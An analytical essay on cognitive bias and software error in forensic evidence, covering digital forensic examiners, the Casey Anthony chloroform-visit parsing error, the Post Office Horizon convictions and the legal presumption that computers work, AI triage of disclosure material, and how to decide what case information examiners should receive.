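Digital forensic examiners rely on software to turn a phone's stored data into messages, web visits and locations, and they decide where to look and what the results mean. This work requires judgment, though it seems to require less than interpreting a smudged fingerprint or a DNA mixture, because a phone either holds a message or does not. OJJDP's *Evaluating digital forensic expert witnesses*, a guide for American prosecutors, defines digital forensics broadly enough to cover all of this, from identifying and collecting data to analysing it for court.

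### From a seized device to a report

The examiner first copies the device's data, a step called acquisition, and calculates a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the copy. A matching hash shows that the copy hasn't changed, but it doesn't show that the copy is complete. Many phone tools can copy only what the phone's operating system releases, so an extraction reported as successful may still lack deleted files or whole apps. Even before acquisition, the investigators' theory determines which devices they seize. If they suspect a woman's husband, they may copy his laptop and never ask for her business partner's.

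Next, the software parses the copy, translating raw data into readable records. Many systems store a time as the number of seconds since a fixed date. Some count from 1970 and others from 2001, so a program that uses the wrong starting point will be 31 years out. An examiner would notice an error that large but could miss an error of one hour. No tool can read every app's data, and decoding an unsupported app by hand is slow, so examiners are more likely to attempt it if they expect its data to help the case.

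A phone can hold hundreds of thousands of records, which the examiner narrows by keyword, date or file type. A search for "knife" will miss "blade", misspellings and photographs of knives, yet an empty result can look like evidence that the suspect never mentioned a knife. Search terms also come from somebody's theory of the crime, so an examiner who looks only for threats the suspect sent may never see those he received.

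The examiner's last step is to interpret the tool's output. A browser may save a picture automatically when the user opens a page, even if the user never scrolls down to it. The tool may then list that picture beside ones the user deliberately downloaded. An examiner who already believes the suspect is guilty may assume that the suspect chose to keep the picture, or that the suspect was the person at the keyboard.

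A parsing error is different from misreading a correctly parsed record. Suppose a phone in London recorded a call in July at 22:30 Coordinated Universal Time, which was 23:30 local time. If the software displays 22:30 and labels it local time, it has made a parsing error. If the software correctly labels the time as universal but the examiner overlooks the label, the examiner has misread a correct record. Checking the raw data would expose the software's error, but checking the software would not reveal the examiner's mistake.

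Peer reviewers may catch neither problem. In Norway and the United Kingdom, reviewers in digital forensics tend to read the report without repeating the analysis behind it.

### Fifty-three examiners and one evidence file

In *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, Sunde and Dror (2021) tested how much examiners' findings depend on what they know about a case. They gave 53 digital examiners the same evidence file. Some received only basic information, while others also learned that the suspect had confessed, had a strong motive or might have been framed. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, the participants came from eight countries, not including the United States, and the study was the first designed to measure both bias and consistency in this field.

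The case information affected what examiners found. Those who had reason to think the suspect was innocent reported the fewest traces of relevant activity, and those who knew of a motive reported the most. The confession had a smaller effect than the motive, although it should have created a stronger expectation of guilt, so that expectation alone does not explain the results. Examiners may have seen less need to keep searching once the suspect had confessed, while a motive may have given them something to look for.

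Experiments on fingerprint examiners looked for bias in how they judged whether two prints matched when both were in front of them. A digital examiner can be influenced before judging anything, and may stop searching early or never open a folder. The report may then contain only true statements and still mislead, because readers cannot see what the examiner left out.

Examiners who received the same information also often disagreed about what was in the file. Sunde and Dror, quoted in The Justice Gap, concluded that this shows "a serious and urgent need for quality assurance in digital forensic examinations".

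The disagreement among examiners is a stronger result than the effect of context. As with the 17 DNA analysts in the Georgia case, it appeared among people who had the same information, so differences in case information cannot explain it. The effect of context depends on comparing groups of about 13 people each. A comparison of two groups that small has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least slightly larger than one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread among examiners in the same group. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the experiment cannot estimate its size precisely. Participants also knew that no real suspect depended on their work.

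Forensic Resources' *Results from a black box study for digital forensic examiners* reports wide variation in accuracy in a separate test of examiners, which supports the finding about consistency. Completing a certification programme was the only recorded characteristic associated with higher scores. The others included education, laboratory accreditation and type of work. The programmes may have improved examiners' skills, or more capable examiners may have been more likely to complete them.

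Low agreement between examiners means a second full examination could be more useful than a second reading of the first report. If two examiners each independently find 60 percent of the relevant traces, together they will find 84 percent.

### One visit or 84

When Casey Anthony was tried in Florida for murdering her two-year-old daughter, Caylee, prosecutors repeatedly cited evidence that someone had used the family computer to visit a web page about chloroform 84 times, though the true number was almost certainly one. They said the visits pointed to a planned killing. The jury acquitted Anthony of murder in July 2011.

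The visit appeared in a deleted Firefox history file, which the sheriff's office had recovered from disk space that the computer treated as free. Forensic Focus' *Computer Evidence in the Casey Anthony Trial* describes two reports that the office made on the file. The first, made in August 2008 with a program called NetAnalysis, listed one visit to the page. The second, made in December 2009 with a program called CacheBack, listed 84.

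Digital Detective, which makes NetAnalysis, obtained the raw file after the trial and found that it indicated a single visit. The company had an obvious interest in the answer, but so did John Bradley, who designed CacheBack, and he agreed. According to KSL's *Software designer behind 84 chloroform searches in Casey Anthony trial*, Bradley said that one Google search for chloroform had led to one visit. Anthony's lawyer, Jose Baez, argued that the order of the entries in the first report showed that the 84 visits were to MySpace. CacheBack had apparently assigned one page's visit count to another.

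The number 84 came from a parsing error in CacheBack, not from anyone misreading its report. If that report had been the only evidence available, accepting the number would not have been automation bias. But the sheriff's office had had a report with a different number since 2008, and KSL reports that police used CacheBack to verify the earlier searches. The check worked to the extent that it produced a conflicting number, but the prosecution still used the higher one.

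That choice is consistent with confirmation bias, but prosecutors may simply have trusted the newer report more. While testifying, Bradley learned that another program had found only one visit, and he then discovered the fault. Jurors heard about both reports but not about Bradley's correction. The prosecutors denied acting unethically and cited a misdirected email about the software, according to ABA Journal's *Casey Anthony Prosecutors Defend Their Ethics, Cite Misdirected Email on Software Issues*.

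The mistakes did not all favour the prosecution. ClickOrlando's *Cops, prosecutors botched Casey Anthony evidence* found that investigators had sent prosecutors a spreadsheet of web activity for June 16, 2008, a key date in the case. It listed 17 entries from Internet Explorer but left out 1,247 from Firefox, the browser investigators knew Anthony had preferred for months. The missing entries included a search for "foolproof suffocation". Investigators determined to incriminate her would hardly have left that out, so carelessness explains the omission better than bias does.

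### What a second tool can detect

Dual-tool checking means running the same data through two programs and comparing the results. It is good at revealing a fault that only one program has, as it did here, but it doesn't show which program is right. To find out, someone has to decode the raw record by hand or run both programs on a test file with a known number of visits.

Two forensic programs from different companies are not always independent checks, because if they have the same fault, they will agree on the wrong answer. Suppose each misreads 2 percent of records. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same record about once in 2,500. But if half of each program's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same borrowed code or the same misunderstanding of a file format, both will be wrong about one record in 100, which is 25 times as often.

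A second tool also can't recover data that nobody gave it. Two programs could have agreed on all 17 Internet Explorer entries without revealing that the Firefox history was missing. Even two correct reports of a single visit would not show who had made it or why. The page described the use of chloroform in the 1800s, and an examiner who treated the visit as research for a murder would be making an inference that neither program could check.

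### Shortfalls at the Post Office

Software records can become the main evidence in a criminal investigation even if no forensic examiner looks at them. Britain's Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu, in branches run by subpostmasters. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If the cash counted came to less, the branch had a shortfall, which Post Office investigators often treated as proof of theft or false accounting.

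A shortfall is the difference between what the software calculates a branch should hold and what it actually holds. If the software overstates the first figure by £5,000, then £5,000 that never existed appears to be missing. A theft of £5,000 would produce the same shortfall, so an investigator cannot tell from the number alone whether the cause was theft or a software error. The investigator would have to look for other evidence, such as unexplained money in the subpostmaster's bank account or similar unexplained differences at other branches.

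The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites a reported total of more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. Convictions would have risen whether the software was catching thieves who would once have escaped or reporting false shortfalls, but a prosecutor who trusted it could have seen the increase as proof that it was catching thieves.

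Even rare software faults can account for most apparent thefts. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, theft causes a large shortfall at 20 of them in a year, and the software creates a false one at 1 percent of the others. Investigators will see about 120 shortfalls, about 100 of them false. Although the software works properly at 99 percent of the branches without theft, only about one in six shortfalls is caused by theft.

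In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in a civil case brought by subpostmasters that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024 through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. In doing so, Parliament recognised that the evidence was too unreliable for the convictions to stand, but because the act applied to a whole class of convictions, it did not establish that everyone in that class was innocent.

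Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that the Post Office is opposing appeals against convictions linked to Capture, a program some branches used before Horizon, although an influential group has told it there is a "clear case" that the convictions are unsafe.

### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made the Horizon evidence harder to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to believe improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the section.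 Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The presumption can be rebutted. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), once a defendant shows that the software may not have worked properly, the party relying on it must prove that it did. Showing this can be difficult. A subpostmaster who suspected a bug would usually have needed error logs held by the Post Office or Fujitsu, but it was hard to argue for access to them without evidence of a bug. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that subpostmasters lacked the computing or accounting skills to find the fault themselves. *Briefing presumption that computers are reliable* describes the challenge as frequently insurmountable when a large institution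 runs the system.

Between January and April 2025, the ministry asked for evidence on whether to change the rule. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence generated by software, including AI, and leave out evidence "merely captured / recorded by a device". Its examples of device-recorded evidence included text messages, photographs and mobile phone extraction reports.

The last example is hard to defend. A phone may have recorded a message, but another program produced the extraction report. That program decoded the time, matched a number to a contact and inferred whether the user deleted the message. The 84 visits came from the same type of report, made from a computer instead of a phone. A better boundary would separate the message itself from everything the extraction software has added or translated.

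In the House of Lords in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed amending the Victims and Courts Bill to restore section 69. She argued that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March, she proposed a more limited scheme, under which a court could admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but would otherwise have to be satisfied that the evidence was reliable. She withdrew both amendments, the second after the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, indicated that she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases.

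The main argument for the presumption is that computers produce evidence in a huge number of cases, including routine driving offences, and proving that each computer worked could cause long delays. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring such proof in every case. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, replied to this kind of argument in the March debate. He cited a letter from the minister describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, where criminal courts had not ground to a halt. The comparison doesn't show how much delay those requirements cause, but Chakrabarti's second amendment would have avoided most of the delay by not applying to unchallenged evidence.

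In May, the committee approved a narrower change on how to comply with existing hearsay law when a computer system produces both hearsay (statements made outside court) and direct evidence. It sent the draft to ministers, who were to consult the peers involved in the debates. Members signed a new set of rules at the committee's June meeting, but the minutes do not mention computer evidence. The presumption therefore remains in place, and the ministry has not yet announced a replacement.

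### AI that chooses what the examiner sees

Police increasingly want software to do more than display records. In July 2026, the British government announced plans for AI to review and summarise digital evidence, starting with pilots that could lead to all police forces using it in 2027. An average fraud case contains more than 4 million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Triage software ranks these documents by likely relevance so officers can start with the most promising ones. A language model can also summarise them or answer questions about them.

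A language model can invent a message or misreport a real one. *Scout* (2025), which presents a language-model system for finding digital evidence quickly, cites work by Scanlon and colleagues on ChatGPT in digital investigations. They advised heavy human supervision and proofreading of anything it produced. They studied early versions of ChatGPT. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but an agency would still need to measure how many its own system makes on phones and computers like those it seizes.

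Proofreading can catch an invented message, because the officer can look for the original, but it is much less useful for catching omissions. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pilot in which a classification system consistently gave non-English chats a low priority, which delayed the examination of relevant Arabic messages. An officer could have confirmed that every highly ranked English message was genuine without discovering this problem.

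Suppose a phone holds 100,000 messages, 50 of them relevant, and the software selects 500 that include 45 of the relevant ones. A careful officer who reads all 500 will find those 45, but nothing will indicate that five others exist. If the officer also checked a random 1,000 of the rejected messages, the chance of finding even one of the five would be only about 5 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require reading about 45,000 rejected messages, which would remove most of the benefit of using the software.

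The examiner's hypothesis also shapes the instructions given to the tool. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* gives the example of a fraud inquiry with five million documents. A system instructed to look for knowledge of the fraud may find emails containing "scheme" or "fake" but miss an ordinary-looking email that helps the defence. Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that might reasonably assist the accused, so missing that email could make the trial unfair even if every document the system selected was relevant. A second search for evidence of innocence would help, though the system might still not identify an ordinary-looking email as important.

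Dependable error rates for these systems in real casework are scarce, and there appears to be no published experiment that tests whether digital examiners rely on them too much. To run one, researchers could give examiners the same device with an accurate AI summary, a summary containing an invented message, a summary omitting an important message, or no summary, then record which mistakes they found and whether they searched beyond the summary. Skitka's experiments with students give reason to test for both kinds of mistake. An examiner who has days to search a phone might do much better than the students, or might have so many messages to read that the extra time makes little difference.

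## Why examiners think they and their technology are free of bias

Many forensic examiners feel they are objective, even when they think bias is a problem in their profession, and some expect software to protect them from it. Examiners who feel this way have little reason to accept most remedies for bias, which either keep information from them or have someone else repeat their work.

### The bias blind spot

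The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in other people's judgments more readily than in one's own. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students. One was taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Another class also rated themselves as less biased than their own classmates, at 5.05 against 5.85, which suggests that the gap doesn't come only from Stanford students reasonably expecting to think more clearly than most people.

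But the second class thought they were at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task would take. People can notice these failings in themselves, for example when they miss a deadline. Pronin and colleagues therefore argued that vanity only partly explains why people think they are less biased than others. People cannot observe the mental processes that bias their judgment, so a biased judgment seems objective to them.

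Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, called a related mistake the introspection illusion. People look for bias in themselves by searching their own thoughts and motives, but they judge other people more by what those people do. Suppose an examiner hears about a confession and then identifies a doubtful print. The examiner remembers no wish to help the police and concludes that the confession had no effect. Even an accurate memory would be poor evidence for this, because the confession could have changed how the ridges looked to the examiner without creating such a wish. A colleague might notice that the examiner identifies more doubtful prints after confessions, a pattern the examiner could not discover by introspection.

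Later experiments have repeatedly found the blind spot, but its cause is less certain. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, asked 404 adults about six biases. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their own susceptibility at 4.36 and the average respondent's at 4.84. Those who relied more on introspection when judging themselves than when judging others had only slightly larger blind spots, and this difference in reliance accounted for about 1 percent of the variation between people. The result is evidence against introspection as the main reason some people have larger blind spots than others. It is weaker evidence about the average gap, which introspection could still explain if nearly everyone relies on it more when judging themselves.

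Mandel and colleagues found more support for an explanation based on the questionnaires, which usually begin with a statement that people in general show a certain bias. Participants who give the average person a high rating may just be repeating that statement, which doesn't establish whether they show the bias themselves. As this explanation predicts, ratings of other people varied less than self-ratings and were more often above the middle of the scale. But people also know less about the average person than about themselves, which could produce a similar pattern.

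### What examiners say about their own judgments

For *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (2017), Kukucka, Kassin, Zapf and Dror surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners from 21 countries. They asked the examiners whether cognitive bias was a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole and in their own field, and whether it influenced their own judgments. In a companion survey, *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Mental Health Assessment* (2018), Zapf and the same colleagues questioned 1,099 mental health professionals who evaluate people for courts, for example to determine whether a defendant is fit to stand trial.

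| Share who agreed | Forensic science examiners | Forensic mental health evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Bias is a concern in forensic science as a whole | 71% | 86% |
| Bias is a concern in their own field | 52% | 79% |
| Bias influences their own judgments | 26% | 52% |

Most of the examiners and 87 percent of the evaluators also believed that consciously trying to set expectations aside makes a person less likely to be biased.

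The evaluators were twice as likely as the examiners to acknowledge bias in their own judgments. Yet in both groups, the share who acknowledged bias was lower for their own judgments than for their own field, by almost the same amount (27 and 26 percentage points). Evaluators who had received training about bias were more likely to regard it as a concern, while more experienced evaluators were less likely to. Experience may make evaluators more confident, but those who qualified long ago may also have learned less about bias when they trained.

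Surveys of this kind can show that some people must be wrong, but not which ones. In another study by Pronin and colleagues, 91 students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits, including objectivity, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. If "average" means the middle of the group, at most 46 could have been right, so at least 33 were mistaken. If it means the arithmetic mean, this doesn't follow, because a few very low scores could place most people above it. The researchers then told the students that most people overrate themselves in this way, but only 19 of the 79 accepted that their own ratings had been too favourable.

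The examiners' answers are harder to interpret because the three questions did not ask them to compare themselves directly with a typical colleague. Suppose bias influences 26 percent of examiners and all of them admit it. The other 74 percent would be right to say that it does not influence them, and everyone could still be right to call it a concern for the field. The gap therefore shows that many examiners are mistaken only if bias is also common among those who deny it. Experiments on forensic practitioners make that likely, but they measure effects on groups and usually cannot identify which examiners would have concluded differently without the added information.

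An examiner's denial of bias is not evidence of bias either. People can also think they were influenced when they were not. This may have happened in Hall and Player's study, where fingerprint examiners felt that case details had affected them, but the two groups' conclusions did not differ.

### Dror's six fallacies

Dror's *Cognitive and Human Factors in Expert Decision Making* (2020) lists six mistaken beliefs about bias:

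- Only unethical people are biased.
- Only incompetent people, the "bad apples", are biased.
- Experts are immune because of their training and experience.
- Technology guarantees protection from human bias.
- Other experts are biased, but I am not.
- People who know about bias can overcome it by willpower.

Examiners who think bias is a sign of dishonesty or incompetence will hear a warning about it as an accusation, and the honest, capable ones will reject it. Kukucka (2021), in *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Science*, tried to remove the accusation by telling his audience that bias is "NOT an ethical, motivational, or competency issue". A well-trained examiner who doesn't want a conviction can still be biased, but Kukucka's statement is slightly too broad. An examiner who wants a conviction may be more biased, and a poorly trained one may find more prints ambiguous.

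The belief in willpower is more tempting because it accepts that bias exists, but to correct a bias by effort, an examiner has to know its direction and size. In the threshold model described earlier, suppose the threshold for a match is 7 and a confession adds 1.5 to the evidence. An examiner looking at evidence of 6 would then judge it to be 7.5. The examiner might suspect a slight influence and subtract 0.3, which leaves 7.2, still a match. Another examiner, looking at evidence of 8, would judge it to be 9.5 and might subtract 3 to be safe. This leaves 6.5, so the examiner misses a match that both the evidence and the biased judgment would have supported.

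An instruction to ignore the background did not keep the conclusions stable in Dror's experiment with the false Mayfield story.

### What technology can and cannot remove

The belief in technological protection is partly right. If software calculates a similarity score from two images alone, a confession cannot change the calculation. The same version of the program, given the same images and settings, should return the same score whatever the detective has heard. Human examiners are less consistent, as the fingerprint retests showed. But a consistent program also repeats its mistakes, and its protection covers only the calculation. People still make choices at several points:

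- **Training data.** Developers choose the examples from which a face recognition system learns. If these include few people from a particular group, the system may be worse at telling members of that group apart.
- **Input images.** An operator chooses a frame from a video, may crop or brighten it, and decides whether it is good enough to search.
- **Settings.** The operator or agency chooses which database to search and how many candidates to return. In DNA work, the analyst may enter the number of contributors.
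- **Thresholds.** An agency decides how high a score must be before the system returns a candidate or sends an alert.
- **Reading the result.** A person decides whether a candidate is the right one and what the score means, and the score can influence that comparison, as the face experiments showed.

A confession can therefore affect the outcome even when the software calculates every score correctly. Suppose an operator knows that a suspect has confessed, and the first search does not return him. The operator might try a clearer frame, then a tighter crop, and stop when the suspect appears. If he had appeared in the first search, the operator might have accepted the result without trying another image. The operator's expectation would have determined which result reached the detective. A record of every search, including discarded ones, would at least make this visible.

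Training data can cause another kind of bias, which does not depend on anyone's expectations. Suppose that, at the same threshold, a system wrongly returns one stranger in 100,000 from one group and one in 10,000 from another. A search of a million photographs from each group would produce about 10 wrong candidates from the first and 100 from the second. Withholding the confession would not change these numbers. The agency would have to measure each group's error rate and change the system or the threshold.

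What people say about technology may also be a poor guide to how they use it. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers trusted people's ability to identify faces more than a computer's, but labels from either source influenced their ratings equally. Whether an examiner praises software or claims to be suspicious of it may therefore not show how carefully they check its results. To find out whether examiners rely on AI too much, researchers would need to test their decisions as well as survey their attitudes.

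### Whether expertise or training helps

Expertise can improve accuracy without removing the influence of context. The 2019 experiment by van den Eeden and colleagues compared 58 crime scene investigators with 36 students. Before examining a mock scene that could have been a suicide or a killing, some participants heard that it was probably a suicide, some heard that it was a violent death, and others heard nothing. This information influenced their first impressions, and those who expected a violent death secured the most traces. The investigators did not outperform the students.

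Collecting more evidence after a report of violence may be sensible, but a false report of suicide could lead investigators to leave behind the traces that would have disproved it. The experiment is good evidence that experience does not make investigators immune to such information, but much weaker evidence that it influences experts and novices equally. If the researchers divided each group evenly between the three conditions, they would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in susceptibility between experts and novices only if it was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. In the fingerprint experiment by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, novices were more easily influenced than experts.

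Medical experts may be susceptible too. In *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Pathology Decisions* (2021), Dror and colleagues gave 133 forensic pathologists the same medical findings about a child's death. In one version, the child was Black and the carer was the mother's boyfriend. In the other, the child was White and the carer was a grandmother. Pathologists were more likely to call the death a homicide in the first version. Because the researchers changed race and carer together, the result does not show which of them mattered. Some pathologists might also defend considering who the carer was, though considering the child's race is much harder to defend.

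General mental ability does not seem to protect people much from the blind spot. People who scored higher on the reasoning test used by Mandel and colleagues had slightly larger blind spots. They were less susceptible to some of the biases, but this did not explain why they thought themselves less biased than others. For five of the six biases, the size of a person's blind spot was unrelated to how biased their answers were.

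Training has produced better results in some settings. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) studied 290 graduate students who received a single session of training that had reduced confirmation bias in laboratory experiments. The students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without knowing that it tested for bias. Those trained before the case were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. This is encouraging because nobody reminded them about bias during the task. But the task required them to look for evidence against a plan, and that habit is easier to teach than noticing when knowledge of a confession has changed how a fingerprint ridge looks.

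Warnings about specific biases have had only limited success, according to Pronin. In one experiment she describes, teaching people that introspection is a poor way to detect bias eliminated their blind spot, but it remained unclear whether they would then try to correct their judgments. For examiners, the main benefit of such training may be that they become more willing to let someone else withhold a suspect's confession from them, because they would know that they could not tell by introspection whether it had influenced them.

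## Deciding what information an examiner should have

Before a laboratory can withhold information from examiners, someone has to decide what they need to know. A fingerprint examiner needs both prints and may need to know what kind of surface the latent print was on. A workable rule is to give examiners facts that help them interpret the evidence and withhold facts that only make one answer seem more likely.

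### The definition of task relevance

Much of the recent debate starts from the US National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a statement of views that the commission adopted in December 2015, when it was advising the Justice Department. The commission held that examiners should rely only on task-relevant information, which has to meet all of these conditions:

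- The examiner needs it to reach a conclusion.
- The conclusion answers the question in dispute, such as whether the suspect left the print.
- The examiner draws the conclusion from the physical evidence under examination.
- A competent examiner would use the information when correctly applying an accepted method.

Whether a fact is relevant depends on the question the examiner has to answer. Suppose a man says he used a knife only for cooking. An examiner needs this account to judge how his print got onto the blade, but not to judge whether the print is his. An alibi may be excellent evidence that somebody else left the print, but it fails the test because the examiner cannot draw that conclusion from the ridges. The requirement for an accepted method excludes personal habits, such as looking up a suspect's record before a difficult comparison.

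The commission's definition covers only information that the examiner needs, but its appendix describes irrelevant information as information that "does not help" the examiner. This leaves unclear how to classify information that helps but is not necessary, which may include a search algorithm's score.

A more formal test uses conditional independence, which Kaye (2015), in *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests*, connects with the commission's definition. Let *E* be the ridge detail in the latent print, *S* the hypothesis that the suspect left it and *C* a confession. The confession is irrelevant if

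P(*E* | *S*, *C*) = P(*E* | *S*) and P(*E* | not *S*, *C*) = P(*E* | not *S*)

Whether we assume that the suspect left the print or that someone else did, hearing about the confession does not change how probable the ridge detail is, so the likelihood ratio stays the same. Learning that the print was on a curved bottle can change the ratio, because a curved surface makes some distortions more likely.

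### Why good evidence can be irrelevant

Irrelevant information can still make an examiner more accurate. In *A biased opinion*, Stevenage and Bennett found that correct DNA results sometimes improved students' fingerprint comparisons. Kaye accepts that bias can improve accuracy, and notes that statisticians often choose a biased estimator because it tends to be closer to the true value when data are limited. His main reply is that the examiner should report how strong the physical evidence is and leave the judge or jury to combine it with the other evidence, even if the examiner could reach a more accurate conclusion by combining them.

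If the examiner combines the confession with the ridge evidence first, the court will count the confession twice. Suppose the other evidence gives odds of 1 to 100 that the suspect left the print, a confession is 50 times as probable if he did than if he didn't, and the ridges have a likelihood ratio of 20. The correct odds are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 percent. An examiner who includes the confession might report a ratio of 1,000 instead of 20. The court, which has also heard the confession, would then calculate odds of 500 to 1, or 99.8 percent. It could correct the mistake only if the examiner knew how much of the 1,000 came from the confession.

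An examiner's opinion is most valuable when it is formed independently of a confession that turns out to be false. Suppose that 100 suspects confess and 95 of them left the print in question. An examiner who believes every confession will be right 95 times. An examiner who looks only at the ridges might identify 86 of the 95 and exclude four of the other five, and so be right 90 times. The second examiner is less accurate but more useful, because the four exclusions expose false confessions, while the court already has a true confession in each of the nine missed cases.

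Outside information also makes it hard to measure how well a method works. Kaye cites a study in which Houck and Budowle compared microscopic hair examinations with DNA results from the same hairs. The hair examiners had not been shielded from other case information, so their successes may have come partly from what they knew about the cases.

Curley and colleagues argued in a 2020 review that using task-irrelevant information is not necessarily an error and may sometimes help. Thompson (2020), in *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, replied that they had not defined task relevance properly, and that the commission's definition provides a "bright-line standard". Thompson is right that a more accurate answer can be worth less as evidence, but some ordinary facts about a case are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant under that definition.

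### Surfaces, records and databases

The surface on which a fingerprint was left is relevant to the comparison, but its description may contain more than the examiner needs. Knowing that the surface was curved glass helps the examiner explain a stretched ridge. Calling it "the bottle that killed the victim" adds only the seriousness of the crime. Even the neutral description carries some risk, because an examiner who expects a match could also use it to explain away a difference.

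Kaye asked whether an examiner should be denied relevant information that adds little and could seriously distort the judgment. He noted that the commission had taken no view and suggested that the problem might never arise. A related problem arises in every comparison, because the exemplar is both essential and biasing. Mayfield's exemplar led Green to change his reading of five points in the Madrid print. The laboratory has to show the examiner the exemplar, but it can wait until the examiner has recorded an analysis of the latent print, as sequential unmasking requires.

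A confession is irrelevant to whether the ridges match, but it may contain a relevant detail. If the suspect says his hand slipped on a windowsill, that could explain a smear. The laboratory could tell the examiner that slipping is possible without mentioning the confession, but the examiner should still look for signs of slipping in the print itself. Otherwise, the examiner could use a detail from a false confession to explain away real differences between the prints and wrongly identify the suspect.

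A candidate's criminal record is also irrelevant, but an examiner needs the fingerprints police took at each arrest, and perhaps their dates. The prints from Mayfield's teenage arrest, for example, gave a reason to doubt the match. Someone comparing faces may need to know when police took a photograph, because people age, but not why they took it.

The size of the database is harder to classify because its relevance depends on what the examiner reports. Suppose two prints agree so closely that only one unrelated person in 10 million would show such agreement. If prints from the same source always agree this closely, the likelihood ratio is 10 million, whether a detective or a database supplied the suspect.

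The probability that the suspect left the print can still be very different. If a detective's other evidence gives odds of 1 to 100, the print raises them to 100,000 to 1. Suppose instead that there is no other evidence, 50 million people could have left the print, and a search of five million of them finds one whose print agrees this well. On average, 4.5 of the 45 million people outside the database would have prints that agree equally well, so the candidate has only about an 18 percent chance of being the source.

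An examiner who reports a likelihood ratio can leave the size of the database to the court. An examiner who declares an "identification" makes a judgment that also depends on the prior odds, so they should know that the candidate came from a large search. This supports Dror and Mnookin's argument for a higher threshold in such cases.

### Rank and score

Rank and score differ from a confession because the software calculates them from the images. A high score may contain information the examiner lacks, since the software has compared the latent print with millions of others. In face recognition, where good software often outperforms the reviewer, ignoring the score could mean discarding the better evidence.

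An examiner who lets the search score influence their conclusion no longer gives an independent opinion, just like a face reviewer who copies the software's result. ACE-V, the accepted method for comparing fingerprints, also has no step for deciding how much a search score should count for or against a match.

The two tests of relevance lead to different conclusions about the score. Conditional independence does not exclude it, because a high score changes what an examiner should expect the ridges to look like, even when the source is known. The commission's definition suggests excluding it, since an examiner can complete ACE-V without it. But the score would become relevant if a laboratory validated a method that combined it with the examiner's observations. An "accepted" method therefore has to mean one that researchers have tested, because otherwise a laboratory could make almost any information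 relevant by adding it to a manual.

For current fingerprint comparisons, it is better to withhold the software's rank and score until the examiner has recorded a conclusion. It is also better to report the examiner's conclusion and the software's result separately, so that a court can see when they disagree.

Separate reports are not independent evidence. Suppose that, in tests on 10,000 non-matching pairs, the software wrongly declares a match in 100 and examiners do so in 50, while both always recognise true matches. A match declared by the software then has a likelihood ratio of 100, and one declared by an examiner has a ratio of 200. If their errors were independent, the combined ratio would be 20,000. But both may make errors on the same lookalikes. If both are wrong on 40 of the pairs, their agreement has a ratio of only 250, and multiplying the two separate ratios would overstate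 the strength of the evidence by a factor of 80.

To combine them properly, a laboratory would have to test the software and its examiners on the same pairs, using prints like those in its casework. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, by Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, favours methods that use likelihood ratios and have been calibrated and validated under casework conditions. An ordinary search score does not necessarily meet that standard. Until a laboratory knows what a score implies, it should keep the score in the case record and disclose it to the defence, but should not present it as a measure of the strength of the match. Such a number can easily mislead, as the "93 percent match" did in Robert Dillon's case.

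### What submission forms ask for

A laboratory may request irrelevant information before an examiner opens the case. In *Do evidence submission forms expose latent print examiners to task-irrelevant information?* (2019), Gardner, Kelley and colleagues examined 97 forms that accompany evidence sent to laboratories. Many included requests for information with no direct relevance to comparing latent prints. They judged that 16 of the forms (16.5 percent) included requests for information with a high potential for bias and no discernible relevance to the comparison.

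An earlier account of the project by CSAFE, a US forensic statistics research centre, lists a suspect's criminal history, race and age as examples of the information under study. Whether an examiner needs to know a suspect's race depends on the task. FBI examiners could use it to narrow a database search in 2004, but it does not help anyone decide whether two sets of ridges agree. A form could show it to the person running the search but not to the person making the comparison.

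The 16.5 percent is a share of forms and doesn't measure how many examinations were biased, since an investigator may leave a box blank or the examiner may never see the form. But the forms are an easy place to start, because deleting a question takes little work and protects every later case.

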